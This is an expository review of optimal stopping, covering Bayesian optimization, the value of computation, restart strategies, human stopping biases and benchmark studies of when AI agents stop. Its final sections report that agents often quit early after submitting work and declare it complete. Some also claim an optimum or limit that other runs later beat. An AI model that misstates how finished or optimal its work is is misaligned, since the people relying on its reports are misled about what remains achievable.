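### Putting a price on trials in Bayesian optimization

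In Bayesian optimization, the untried settings resemble Weitzman's options, except that each result changes the predictions for the others. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the current model to calculate a reservation value for each setting, then using these values to choose the next trial. A common alternative ranks settings by expected improvement divided by cost. When all trials cost the same, that method picks the same setting whatever the cost is, while an agent using reservation values explores less when that cost is high.

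*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* adds the matching stopping rule. The agent stops when the incumbent is at least as good as every untried setting's reservation value. Equivalently, it stops when no setting's expected improvement exceeds the cost of trying it. That cost replaces the threshold that was hard to choose in the previous section. The user has to supply an exchange rate, such as 1,000 seconds of computing for one percentage point of accuracy.

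The paper proves that, if the agent also chooses its trials by reservation value or by improvement per unit of cost, its expected regret plus total cost is no higher than if it had stopped after the first trial. This is because the agent makes a trial only if the expected improvement at least covers the cost. The guarantee assumes that the model is right, and it is far weaker than Weitzman's, since a strategy can be better than stopping immediately and still be much worse than the best one. The authors believe it is the first guarantee of its kind for Bayesian optimization, and in their experiments many other stopping rules did worse than stopping immediately.

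They tested the rule on 35 tasks from LCBench, a collection of training results for neural networks, and scored it on regret plus cost. It ranked in the top three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 tasks and first on 7 to 14, depending on the price of computing and the method of choosing trials. The gap rule from the previous section often ran to the limit of 200 trials, which worsens its score when trials add to the cost. But on two of three image datasets in another benchmark, simpler rules did better than the new one, including a rule that stops after five trials without improvement. Unstable early estimates could also make the new rule unreliable, so the researchers didn't let any rule stop the search during the first 20 trials.

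This rule looks only one step ahead, and Bayesian optimization isn't monotone in general. In *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limitation matters when an agent can pause and resume the training of several neural networks. Each step trains one network a little further, and the agent's payoff is the best score so far minus a fixed penalty per step. A step that isn't worthwhile on its own may still make a later one possible, or show that a different network is worth training further.

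To check the one-step rule against the true optimum, the researchers reduced the problem to 840 small cases, each with three networks and two remaining steps. According to the model, stopping was optimal in 72.5% of the cases and lost less than the price of one step in 89.8%. Most of the mistakes occurred at the lower prices, where 68% of the stops were optimal, compared with 84% at the two highest prices. A low price makes it more attractive to take a step for what might follow.

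Vu and colleagues then added a correction. Before stopping, the agent checks whether a two-step plan would be worth more, and if so it takes one more step. If the model is right, this can't lower the expected payoff. They tested the correction on recorded training runs from three benchmarks, at seven prices each. It clearly helped in two of the 21 combinations and clearly hurt in three, all on LCBench, where the extra training evidently gained less than the model predicted.

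Improving the model helped more reliably. The researchers compared three versions that differed in how much one network's training curve affected predictions for the others. Each increase in this effect raised the one-step rule's average payoff, and did not significantly lower the payoff for any combination of benchmark and price. The researchers had not fitted any of these models to the training curves, and doing so might change the value of the two-step check.

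### The value of thinking longer

Many agents use most of their resources on computation rather than on trials in the outside world. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that an agent should treat each computation as an action that uses resources and has a value. The value is how much the computation is expected to improve the agent's final action.

Suppose an agent is about to choose plan A, which is worth $100. Plan B is equally likely to be worth $70 or $110, and a computation that costs $3 would reveal which. Half the time the agent would switch to B and gain $10, so the computation is worth $5 on average, which is more than it costs, and the agent should run it. If B were worth either $70 or $95, the same computation would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose A in either case. By this standard, the two months spent on the proof for the walk to 81,998 bars had no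 value to anyone who only wanted to take the walk, because the route stayed the same.

Calculating the value of every possible sequence of computations is usually impractical, so Russell and Wefald mostly looked one computation ahead. In 2001, Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to look further when a program's past runs are good predictors of its progress. They considered anytime algorithms, which can return a usable solution whenever they are interrupted. They used earlier runs to estimate how likely the program is to move from its current quality to each higher level in a given time. They then used dynamic programming, working backwards from the end, to find the best decision for each combination of quality and elapsed time.

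Suppose a program has a plan worth $10, and each minute of computing costs $2. Each minute, a $10 plan has a 50% chance of becoming a $12 plan, and a $12 plan has a 50% chance of becoming a $40 plan. An agent that considers only the next minute would stop, because the expected gain is $1 and the cost is $2. But reaching the $40 plan takes four minutes on average and costs $8, so continuing is worth $32, compared with $10 for stopping. Hansen and Zilberstein's method accounts for these later gains, and it can also schedule how often to check the program's progress when checking has a cost. More recently, researchers have fitted a stopping model to the runs of AI agents.

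### When there is other work to do

The price of a trial often depends on what else the agent could do with its time. The ecologist Eric Charnov analysed this in 1976 for an animal that feeds in patches. Food becomes harder to find the longer the animal stays in a patch, but travelling to the next one takes time. If the animal gains $g(t)$ by staying for a time $t$ and needs a time $T$ to travel, its average rate of gain is $g(t)/(t+T)$. This is highest when

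$$g'(t)=\frac{g(t)}{t+T}.$$

According to the marginal value theorem, a foraging animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate it can achieve overall, including the time spent traveling between patches.

An agent with a long queue of programs to speed up has the same problem. Suppose it reads each program's code for $T$ minutes, then saves $10\sqrt t$ dollars by working on the program for $t$ minutes. The equation gives $t=T$, so the agent should work on each program for as long as it took to read it. If reading takes 4 minutes, the agent saves $20 every 8 minutes, an average of $2.50 a minute, and leaves each program while still saving money at that rate. Working on each program for 25 minutes would lower the average to $1.72 a minute, though it would be the right choice if reading took 25 minutes.

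Each of these programs still has plenty of room for improvement, but whether the agent stopped too early depends on the rest of the queue. If the program is the last one, the agent has no reason to stop while it is still saving $2.50 a minute, unless its time has some other cost.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the curve $g$. When gains come as occasional large finds, a few minutes without progress may mean that the program is exhausted or only that the agent has been unlucky. The agent has to estimate which is the case, as in search with learning.

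### Restarting instead of stopping

An agent can also abandon one run and continue the search. This is particularly useful when waiting times are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long waits are fairly common. Suppose the chance that a run needs more than $t$ minutes to reach its target is $1/\sqrt t$ for every $t$ above 1. Half of all runs finish within 4 minutes, but the average wait is infinite. A run that has already lasted 100 minutes has a 71% chance of needing more than 200 in total.

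If the agent instead restarts with fresh random choices every 2.9 minutes, the average wait drops to 5.8 minutes. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved in 1993 that when the distribution of run times is known, the best strategy is to restart after a suitable fixed time. For some distributions that time is infinite, so the agent should never restart. If the agent doesn't know the distribution, it can use run lengths of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The expected total time then exceeds the best possible by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of that best time. No strategy can guarantee a substantially better result for all distributions.

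Restarting wastes time if a run is making hidden progress. The network that grokked the odd-even task needed almost 10,000 epochs, so restarting it every 5,000 might have prevented it from ever succeeding. The theory also assumes that the agent can recognize success. In open-ended optimization, the agent has to set a target first, and will restart forever if no solution reaches that target.

### Deciding how long to decide

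Working out whether another trial is worthwhile takes effort too. The agent could first work out whether that effort is worthwhile, but this calculation would also take effort, and so on without end. This is a practical problem. The computing time for the two-step check by Vu and colleagues grows with the cube of the number of networks, compared with the square for the one-step rule, and their payoff doesn't account for computing time in either case.

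An agent can do the lengthy computation for deciding when to stop once and reuse the result. Hansen and Zilberstein's agent calculates its stopping policy before the run and then only has to look up each decision. This makes sense if the agent will face many similar problems.

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people and organizations lack the information and computing power to optimize, so they take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. To decide when to stop, the searcher needs only an aspiration level, the standard an option must meet to be good enough. This level may rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

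The reservation value is an aspiration level, so a satisficer who happens to choose it behaves optimally. The table shows what happens with other levels when draws are uniform and each costs 0.02.

| The agent accepts anything above | Average draws | Average value found | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
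| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.01 |

Any aspiration level between 0.6 and 0.9 gives at least 0.75, so calculating the best level would gain at most 0.05. If the calculation would cost more than that, the agent does better with a rough guess. But an agent that insists on 0.99 loses more than the best possible solution is worth. It can avoid most of that loss by lowering its aspiration level as failures accumulate.

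## How people misjudge when to stop

A rough aspiration level does little harm if it is close to the best one. In experiments, though, people often misjudge when to stop in predictable ways. They tend to underestimate how much they could still find, which makes them give up too early, and they treat money already spent as a reason to continue, which makes them go on too long.

### Too early at first, too late near the end

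Psychologists have tested people on the secretary problem many times (e.g. Seale and Rapoport, 1997). *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* (Baumann, Singmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that people usually start accepting applicants sooner than the 37% rule prescribes. Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy (2006) also found early stopping in two experiments that paid participants more for choosing better applicants. Their participants overestimated the quality of early applicants and gave too little thought to those still to come. The best of the first four applicants, for example, is on average better than only about 80% of the field.

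In a task closer to shopping, Baumann and colleagues had 129 participants look for a cheap plane ticket in each of 200 rounds. Each round offered up to ten prices, shown one at a time and drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of $180 and a standard deviation of $20. Participants could not return to a rejected price, and if they reached the tenth they had to take it. Beforehand, they practised on sample prices until they had a good idea of the distribution.

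The best strategy can be found by working backwards. A shopper who rejects the ninth ticket will pay $180 on average for the tenth, so they should accept the ninth at any price below $180. A shopper who follows this rule pays $172 on average after rejecting the eighth ticket, so the limit for the eighth is $172. The limit for the first ticket is about $156. It rises by only about a dollar from the first ticket to the second, but by $8 from the eighth to the ninth.

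The participants instead raised their limit by roughly the same amount at every step. As a result, they accepted early tickets too readily and were too demanding near the end. They accepted the ninth ticket 28% of the time, when 50% would have been right. On average they stopped at ticket 4.7 instead of 5.2, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that people simply stop too early. Participants earned only 6% less than the best strategy would have.

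In a second experiment, with 272 people, whether participants stopped too early or too late depended on how common good prices were. They searched too long when most tickets cost nearly $200 and bargains were rare, and stopped too early when most tickets were cheap and a few were very expensive, although the average price was $170 in both cases. A third experiment used realistic prices for 60 products sold on Amazon, and its 95 participants again accepted too readily at first and held out too long at the end.

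### Search costs, caution and wrong beliefs

Stopping early isn't a mistake if looking at another option takes effort that the experimenter left out of the calculation. But that effort can only justify stopping sooner, so it can't explain why people turned down good ninth tickets or searched too long when bargains were rare. Risk aversion can't explain this either, because a cautious shopper would take a $175 ticket in ninth place rather than gamble on the tenth. Effort or risk aversion could still contribute to early stopping at the start of a round.

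Random mistakes also shorten searches, because a shopper who accepts a ticket by mistake ends the round, while one who rejects a ticket by mistake may still find another. Baumann and colleagues allowed for such mistakes in their model and still found that the limit rose in a nearly straight line.

Wrong beliefs about the distribution probably don't explain the errors in the first two experiments, since participants had learned the distribution beforehand. Such beliefs matter more when people start without this knowledge. In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues had thousands of players search repeatedly from fixed distributions that they could learn by playing. The players improved dramatically within a few rounds and soon performed almost optimally. Baumann and colleagues found no improvement over 200 rounds, perhaps because their participants already knew the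 price distribution and could improve only their stopping rule.

Economists often infer the cost of searching from how soon people stop. These estimates tend to be higher for more expensive goods, even online, where checking another price takes little effort. In *Search Costs and Context Effects*, Karle, Kerzenmacher and colleagues (2024) reproduced this pattern in an experiment that changed the scale of the prices but kept the effort per price the same. When they accounted for how the general price level affects the way people weigh price differences, the estimated cost no longer depended on the scale and corresponded well to the value of participants' time. Part of the apparently high search cost therefore came from people misjudging what they would gain by searching further.

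### More ideas than people expect

The clearest evidence that people misjudge how much more they can achieve comes from experiments that asked them for a forecast and then had them keep working. In *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, Lucas and Nordgren (2015) gave participants a task for a few minutes, asked how many more ideas or solutions they would produce in a second period of the same length, and then counted how many they produced. Everyone had to work through the second period, so no one could stop early because they disliked the effort.

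| Task | People | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drink for Thanksgiving | 24 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Uses for a cardboard box | 109 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Words made from seven letters | 128 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| Advertising slogans | 105 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Endings for a comedy scene | 45 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Arithmetic problems | 95 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

In the Thanksgiving task, people produced 21.8 ideas on average in the first ten minutes. They correctly predicted that ideas would then come more slowly, but they expected output to fall by more than half, and it fell by less than a third. The comedy writers, who were performers at a large sketch festival and mostly professionals or aspiring professionals, also underestimated themselves, though by less.

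An optimizing agent cares about its best idea, not the number of ideas. If each Thanksgiving idea were equally likely to be the best, the second period would have a 41% chance of containing the best one. If people had produced only as many ideas as they expected, the chance would be 31%. The actual chance may be higher than 41%, because independent raters found the later ideas slightly more original on average, at 1.88 compared with 1.76 on a three-point scale.

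Lucas and Nordgren tested whether making a forecast led people to produce more ideas, as setting a goal sometimes does. In an experiment with 101 people, those who made no forecast produced about as many further ideas (8.65) as those who did (8.70).

Their own explanation is that creative work feels difficult, and people take this as a sign that they are running out of ideas. People who found the first period harder did produce somewhat less in the second (correlation −0.24), but difficulty was much more strongly related to their forecasts (−0.54), so they seem to have read too much into it. The evidence that this is specific to creative work is weaker. In one experiment, difficulty predicted underestimation on word puzzles and not on arithmetic, but the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant.

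In a final experiment, participants spent four minutes thinking of ways for a charity to raise money, earning 2 cents per idea. They then learned that earlier participants had earned an average of 10 cents in another four minutes, and could buy that extra time themselves. When it cost 1 cent, 30% declined, and when it cost 6 cents, 62% did. Those who declined earned 17 cents in total, compared with 30 cents for a group that had to continue.

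Lucas and Nordgren conclude that the people who declined invested too little in persistence. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that people's forecasts were wrong. Those who declined may have been worse at the task. At the higher price, they could also expect a profit of only about 4 cents for four minutes of hard thinking, so someone who disliked the task could reasonably refuse.

People also misjudge how good their later ideas will be. Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming—Your Best Ideas Are Still to Come* (2021) describes experiments that Lucas and Nordgren published in 2020. In one, 165 people predicted their creativity for each minute of a five-minute task. They expected it to decline, but independent raters found that it rose. Another 191 people made the same mistake when judging their ideas afterward. Among 163 others, those who often did creative work expected their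 creativity to stay about the same, which was closer to the truth.

In a caption-writing contest, entrants who believed that the best ideas come first submitted fewer captions and fewer good ones. This correlation doesn't show that the belief caused the weaker results. All these tasks were short and had no obvious limit on the number of good answers. By contrast, an engineer whose program is already near a hardware limit would be wrong to expect later ideas to help as much as earlier ones.

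People may still have some sense of where they could find more ideas. In *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked 32 students to rank ten everyday objects by how well they expected to do at inventing new uses for them. When two objects differed in the number of uses a student later produced, the ranking had ordered them correctly about 59% of the time. The rankings predicted originality no better than chance. But each student gave only one overall ranking, so they may have been thinking mostly about quantity.

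### Money already spent

Sunk costs, the resources an agent has already used and can't recover, should not affect its decision to continue. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. In the scenario, both trips were on the same weekend and they could not return or sell either ticket. Just over half the students chose Michigan. They had been told which trip they expected to enjoy more, and neither trip had any further cost, so wrong beliefs about the future are an unlikely explanation.

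Arkes and Blumer also ran a test with real money, giving random discounts to people buying a $15 season ticket at a university theatre. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 for those who had received $2 or $7 off. Over the last five plays there was no significant difference. With only 54 people in the analysis, even the early difference was barely significant in a one-sided test.

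In their best-known question, an airline company is deciding whether to spend money on a plane that radar can't detect, when a competitor already sells a better one. If the company had invested $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish it. If the company had not started and the whole plane would cost $1 million, only 10 of 60 would go ahead. The result was the same when the new plane would cost $10 million.

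Neither comparison isolates the effect of the sunk cost. In the first scenario, about $1 million turns an almost finished plane into a complete $10 million one. In the others, either the same money buys only a $1 million plane, or the same plane costs ten times as much. Past spending can justify continuing if it made the rest of the project cheaper. Finishing may still be a mistake because the competitor's plane is better, but some of the difference between the groups could be reasonable.

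Barry Staw's 1976 experiment suggested that people persist with failing projects partly because they feel responsible for them. According to Arkes and Blumer, business students who felt responsible for an earlier investment put more money into it when it had failed than when it had succeeded. Staw's explanation was that people want to justify their past decisions, and continuing a failing project for this reason became known as escalation of commitment. Later evidence is mixed. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers published a failed replication in 2021, listed in the bibliography of *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, but Leadership IQ's *The Sunk Cost Fallacy* reports that a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found that responsibility does increase escalation.

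Self-justification can't be the whole explanation, because people also respond to other people's losses. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports eight experiments with 6,076 participants, in which people changed their choices because of costs someone else had incurred.

The sunk-cost effect has fairly good support, but its size varies. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 estimates and found clear evidence for the effect. They distinguish decisions to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions to continue a project, which are closer to the decision an optimizer faces. The effect fades with time for decisions to use something already paid for.

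Much of the evidence on sunk cost effects comes from hypothetical questions. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* calls the evidence from actual behaviour limited and inconsistent. The evidence may be weaker still for mental effort, which is mostly what a person puts into improving a program. Bogdanov (2026) mentions an earlier finding that past mental work affected later choices, but a series of direct replications failed to reproduce it.

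Sunk costs can also arise from the search itself. *Culture Moderates Biases in Search Decisions* cites Kogut's 1990 research as evidence that past search costs often influence whether people continue. In principle, this influence could make people search too long or stop too early. Suppose a shopper has spent $8 looking for a better price, and another look would cost $3 for an expected gain of $2. The shopper should stop, but may continue so that the $8 won't seem wasted. If the expected gain were $5, the shopper should continue, but may stop because the search already seems too expensive.

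### Both errors in one project

People can be prone to both giving up too early and persisting too long because the two errors can have separate causes. Lucas and Nordgren's participants misjudged what they would still find, although nothing they had spent was at stake. In the ski question, people knew which trip they would enjoy more, but many still chose based on past spending. The two causes can also interact. Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the radar-proof plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% if the company had already invested and 34% if it had not. Past spending may have made the students more optimistic, though an almost finished plane may also have a better chance of success.

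Suppose an engineer has spent 40 hours tuning a program. Another ten hours of tuning would cost $1,000 and save $400 on average. Trying a new algorithm would also cost $1,000 and would save $3,000 on average, but the engineer expects it to save only $800. The engineer keeps tuning so as not to waste the 40 hours, and never tries the new algorithm because it doesn't seem worth the money.

Correcting only one of these errors may not be enough. If the engineer ignores sunk costs, they will stop tuning, but they will also end the whole search, because the new algorithm still looks like a loss of $200. A general instruction to persist could be worse, since the engineer might spend another ten hours tuning. To make the right choice, the engineer needs a better estimate of what the new algorithm could save.

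## How AI agents decide to stop

Researchers can study the stopping decisions of AI agents more closely than those of people, because the logs contain every attempt and the agent's final message. In these logs, some models usually stop with most of their time unused, while others keep working long after their last improvement.

### Most runs end before the deadline

*Long-Horizon Scaling*, by Zheng and colleagues, analyses agents' runs on two benchmarks. AutoLab has 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up GPU programs, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a limit of 20 hours. Both benchmarks score intermediate versions of the agent's work out of 100, and only the best version counts, so an agent can't lower its score by continuing.

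On AutoLab, the agents themselves ended 66% of the 665 runs, typically after using 32% of the time allowed. FrontierSWE covers nine models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. Of its 1,517 runs, 77% ended before the limit, typically about halfway through. The benchmark doesn't record why a run ended, but nearly all the runs that ended early did so shortly after the agent had submitted work.

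The seven models on AutoLab behaved very differently. The last two columns of the table show the points each model gained after the first 5% of the time limit, first per full time limit allotted and then per full time limit the model actually worked.

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Time used in a typical run | Points per limit allotted | Points per limit worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
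| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained the least relative to the time they were allowed, but the most relative to the time they used. Their gains per unit of time used were high partly because they stopped early, and improvements come faster early in a run. But the two models also ranked first and third between 5% and 20% of the time limit, when most runs of every model were still going. A model's score at the deadline therefore depends on how long it chooses to work as well as how well it works.

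When some agents stop early, the average progress curve also makes improvements seem to run out faster than they do. Average progress in the AutoLab runs slowed by a factor of almost nine between the early part of the runs and the last 40% of the time limit. About 28% of that slowdown, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from agents that had already stopped.

### Agents stop after handing in work

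To find out what triggers a stop, Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Runs that had improved more recently were more likely to stop, the opposite of what would happen if agents stopped for lack of progress. This was because an improvement requires a submission, and agents tend to stop right after submitting. Once they accounted for the time since the last submission, Zheng and colleagues found that neither a recent improvement nor the current score predicted stopping.

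Agents usually didn't stop right after setting a new best score. The last submission before a stop set one only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs. On AutoLab, when a submission's description suggested that the agent was wrapping up, the agent stopped within one step 31% of the time, compared with 5% for other submissions. The agents seem to treat the task as work to deliver, so they stop once they have delivered it, regardless of how much more work might improve the result.

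In 87% of the AutoLab runs that agents ended themselves, the agent said in its final message that the work was complete. It mentioned time in only 3%. Agents checked the clock in only 10% of all runs. In about 11% of the stops, the agent hadn't decided to stop. It announced a next step but its turn ended, wrote a command as ordinary text instead of running it, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there.

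In 26% of the stops, the agent claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. Another run of the same model on the same task overtook 24% of these runs, compared with 46% of the runs whose agents claimed only completion. The stronger claim is therefore some evidence that little improvement is left, but it is far from proof. The share of these results that someone could beat may be much higher than 24%, since three runs of one model can easily miss the same improvement. But an agent that reported only diminishing returns wasn't necessarily wrong when another run did better.

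### What other runs gained by continuing

For each run that ended early, Zheng and colleagues looked for other runs of the same model on the same task that were still working at that moment and had a score within 5 points. By the deadline, these runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, the gain was 8.4 points when the researchers also required the runs to have a similar plateau and similar recent progress.

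This comparison is observational, because the agents chose whether to continue. An agent that continued may have had a promising idea left, while one that stopped may have run out of ideas. The comparison also can't show how many agents stopped too early, because the extra points took extra hours and neither benchmark specifies how many points an hour is worth.

A more direct test is to tell the agent to keep working when it tries to stop. Zheng and colleagues report that *Infrathon*, a benchmark from November 2026, did this in three runs where agents had declared their work complete, and scores rose by 7% to 25%. Its researchers selected those three runs, so the typical effect could be smaller. Another benchmark, EdgeBench, never accepts an agent's decision to stop. For its five models, 31% to 43% of the gains made between hours 2 and 12 came after hour 6. The GPT models made a larger share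 of their gains late than the other models did, although GPT-5.5 was among the first to quit on AutoLab. Different tasks and model versions could explain some of this contrast.

### Plateaus predict when, headroom predicts how much

If an agent shouldn't stop just because it has submitted something, it needs a better signal. Zheng and colleagues compared two candidates, the length of the plateau and the headroom, which is how far a run's score is below the level that other runs reach on the same task. When two runs of the same model on the same task are 10 points apart, the lower-scoring run has exactly 10 points more headroom, whatever reference level the researchers choose.

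| | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an improvement in the next step if the plateau is twice as long | × 0.92 | × 0.74 |
| Average size of an improvement | 14.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Extra size for a run 10 points behind | 6.5 points | 8.7 points |
| Average gain over the next tenth of the time limit | 6.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Extra gain for a run 10 points behind | 2.4 points | 3.0 points |

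A long plateau made an improvement less likely in the next step (2.5% of the time limit). This effect was clear on FrontierSWE, but on AutoLab it was small enough to be due to chance. Headroom strongly affected the size of the next improvement, while the length of the plateau had no detectable effect on it.

A no-progress rule would have treated two GLM-5.2 runs on one AutoLab task alike, even though one went on to improve much more than the other. After 35% of the time limit, both had gone about a tenth of the limit without improving. The run with a score of 65 later gained another 22.7 points, and the run with a score of 91 gained 1.0.

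Some of this effect is automatic, since a run at 91 can't gain more than 9 points. To check how much, the researchers looked only at scores between 5 and the 75th percentile of other models' final scores. In that range, a run 10 points behind still gained about 1.5 more points on AutoLab and 1.4 more on FrontierSWE over the next tenth of the limit. These differences are roughly half the average gain.

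New best scores also tended to be close to those that other runs of the same model had reached, so much of the extra gain comes from catching up with known results. The finding is therefore very useful for a run that has fallen behind, but less useful for one already ahead of all the others.

### A stopping rule based on headroom

The study turns these findings into a model of when to stop. Let $B$ be the incumbent's score, $R$ the reference level and $g=R-B$ the headroom. After a plateau of length $x$, the next step brings an improvement with probability $\pi(x)$, and the average size of that improvement is $\mu(g)$. If a step costs the equivalent of $c$ points, it is worth taking for its own sake when

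$$\pi(x)\,\mu(g)>c.$$

The model assumes that the chance of an improvement never rises as the plateau grows or as time passes, and that the average improvement never shrinks when there is more headroom. There are then three cases:

1. If $\pi(x)\,\mu(g)>c$, the agent should continue.
2. If $\pi(0)\,\mu(g)\le c$, the agent should stop, even if it has just improved. Headroom can only shrink from here, and the chance of an improvement is never higher than right after the last one, so no later step will be worth its cost either.
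3. In between, the next step isn't worth its cost on its own, but a success would end the plateau and make further successes more likely. The model has no general answer here.

For example, suppose a step is worth taking only if its expected gain is more than 1 point, and a typical improvement closes half of the headroom. The chance that a step brings an improvement is 20% right after a success and 10% after a long plateau. The agent should continue if the headroom is more than 20 points and stop if it is 10 points or less. The length of the plateau can affect the decision only when the headroom is between 10 and 20 points.

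That middle range was fairly narrow in the recorded runs. When Zheng and colleagues estimated the value of the next step from other models' runs, ignoring the plateau did not change the decision at 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE.

### Replaying the runs under other rules

Because the benchmarks recorded intermediate scores, the researchers could calculate what would have happened under different rules. They simulated an earlier stop by cutting a recorded run short, and a restart by switching to another recorded run of the same model on the same task.

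| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new run whenever the agent quits | a single run with the same time limit | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Also start a new run after a plateau of 20% of the limit | new runs only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Stop when headroom no longer justifies the time | the best simpler rule with the same average working time | +5.9 | +5.4 |
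| The same, with plateau length in place of headroom | the best simpler rule with the same average working time | +2.6 | +1.2 |

Starting a new run after the agent quits works mainly because it uses time that would otherwise go unused. The new runs used an extra 26% of the time limit on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. Restarting also works only if the system keeps the best result from all the runs. Keeping the last result instead would have lowered the score by about 8 points compared with a single run.

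Starting a new run after a plateau hurt results because it discarded work that the agent could still build on. Classical restart theory concerns the time to a first success, but here progress accumulates within a run. On AutoLab, even an agent that had gone 30% of the time limit without improvement did 6.2 points better by continuing than a fresh run did in the same time.

The headroom rule is a small program that checks each run every 2.5% of the time limit. It uses the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task as its reference level. It looks up how much those models' runs gained, on average, from a similar position at a similar time. If that gain per unit of time is below a set threshold, the rule ends the search. If the agent quits before then, the rule starts a new run with the remaining time. The table shows the rule's advantage when average working time is half the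 limit. On AutoLab, the rule reached 69.2 points with an average of half the limit, while the best simpler rules needed three quarters of the limit to reach 68.9.

The researchers tuned the simpler rules on the same runs they used for the comparison, which favours those rules. When they chose all settings on half the tasks and tested them on the other half, the headroom rule's advantage was about the same, at 6.3 and 5.5 points.

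Which rule helps depends on the model's usual mistake. On AutoLab, the headroom rule raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tends to work until the deadline, by 14.2 points, but it added less than 2 points each for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Starting a new run after the model quit added 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also erased Claude Opus 4.7's 9-point lead over GPT-5.5, which suggests that the lead came from persistence rather than skill.

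These are replays of old logs, not live tests. They assume an agent would have worked the same way if told it had less time, which is plausible given how rarely agents check the time. They leave out the time needed to set up a new run. They also can't show what an agent would do if someone refused to let it stop, because neither benchmark recorded that.

A more basic limitation is that the rule needs other models' results on the same task to set its reference level. When the researchers measured headroom against the maximum score instead, the rule still gained 2.4 points on AutoLab, but it made no clear difference on FrontierSWE, where most scores are far below the maximum.

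Even when other results are available for comparison, the searches that produced them may all have missed the same improvement. This often happens when language models search within a few design ideas. Low headroom relative to these results is therefore evidence that an agent has caught up with other searches, but not that further improvement is impossible.

### Stopping without a deadline

The agents that wrote GPU code for *Omokage* had no limit on time or cost, so each had to decide for itself when to finish. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the logs of all 840 sessions, one for each of the 28 models on each of the 30 programs. It classed only six stops as justified, five of them by Claude Opus 5.5. To count as justified, a stop had to meet three conditions:

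- The agent said that it could gain no more and gave a reason, such as a measured hardware limit. Calling the result good enough didn't count.
- The reason was correct.
- The agent hadn't continued for long after its last improvement. Three further attempts were already too many, and so was more than a quarter of the session's working time.

This standard is so strict that the other 834 stops can't all have been mistakes. An agent that tries three more ideas and stops when none helps has behaved sensibly if the attempts used few resources, but it fails the third condition. In practice, an agent can pass only by calculating a limit and stopping almost as soon as it reaches it. Even that isn't always wise, because some solutions beat their roofline bounds.

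The types of failure are more informative than the number of justified stops. The four large Claude models (Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) each kept working without further improvement in 14 to 27 of their 30 sessions. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and the seven OpenAI models, which ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, mostly stopped without giving an adequate reason.

The OpenAI models spent an average of 6 to 23 minutes on each program, and their solutions typically reached 7% to 41% of the speed that the roofline bounds allowed. The large Claude models spent 2 to 6 hours and reached 100% to 156%. All the models worked on the same programs, so the OpenAI models missed large improvements. They never compared their results with a calculated or measured limit, while the large Claude models did so in almost every session. An agent that doesn't make this comparison has little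 basis for judging how much more it could gain.

More time doesn't by itself produce better results, though. Gemini 4 Neon had the best overall results, averaging about 76 minutes per program, while GLM-5.3-Flash took almost three hours and typically reached 9% of the bound.

Whether the Claude models persisted too long depends on how much their extra attempts cost and how often the programs will run. At list prices, their sessions cost an average of about $45 each, including the productive part.

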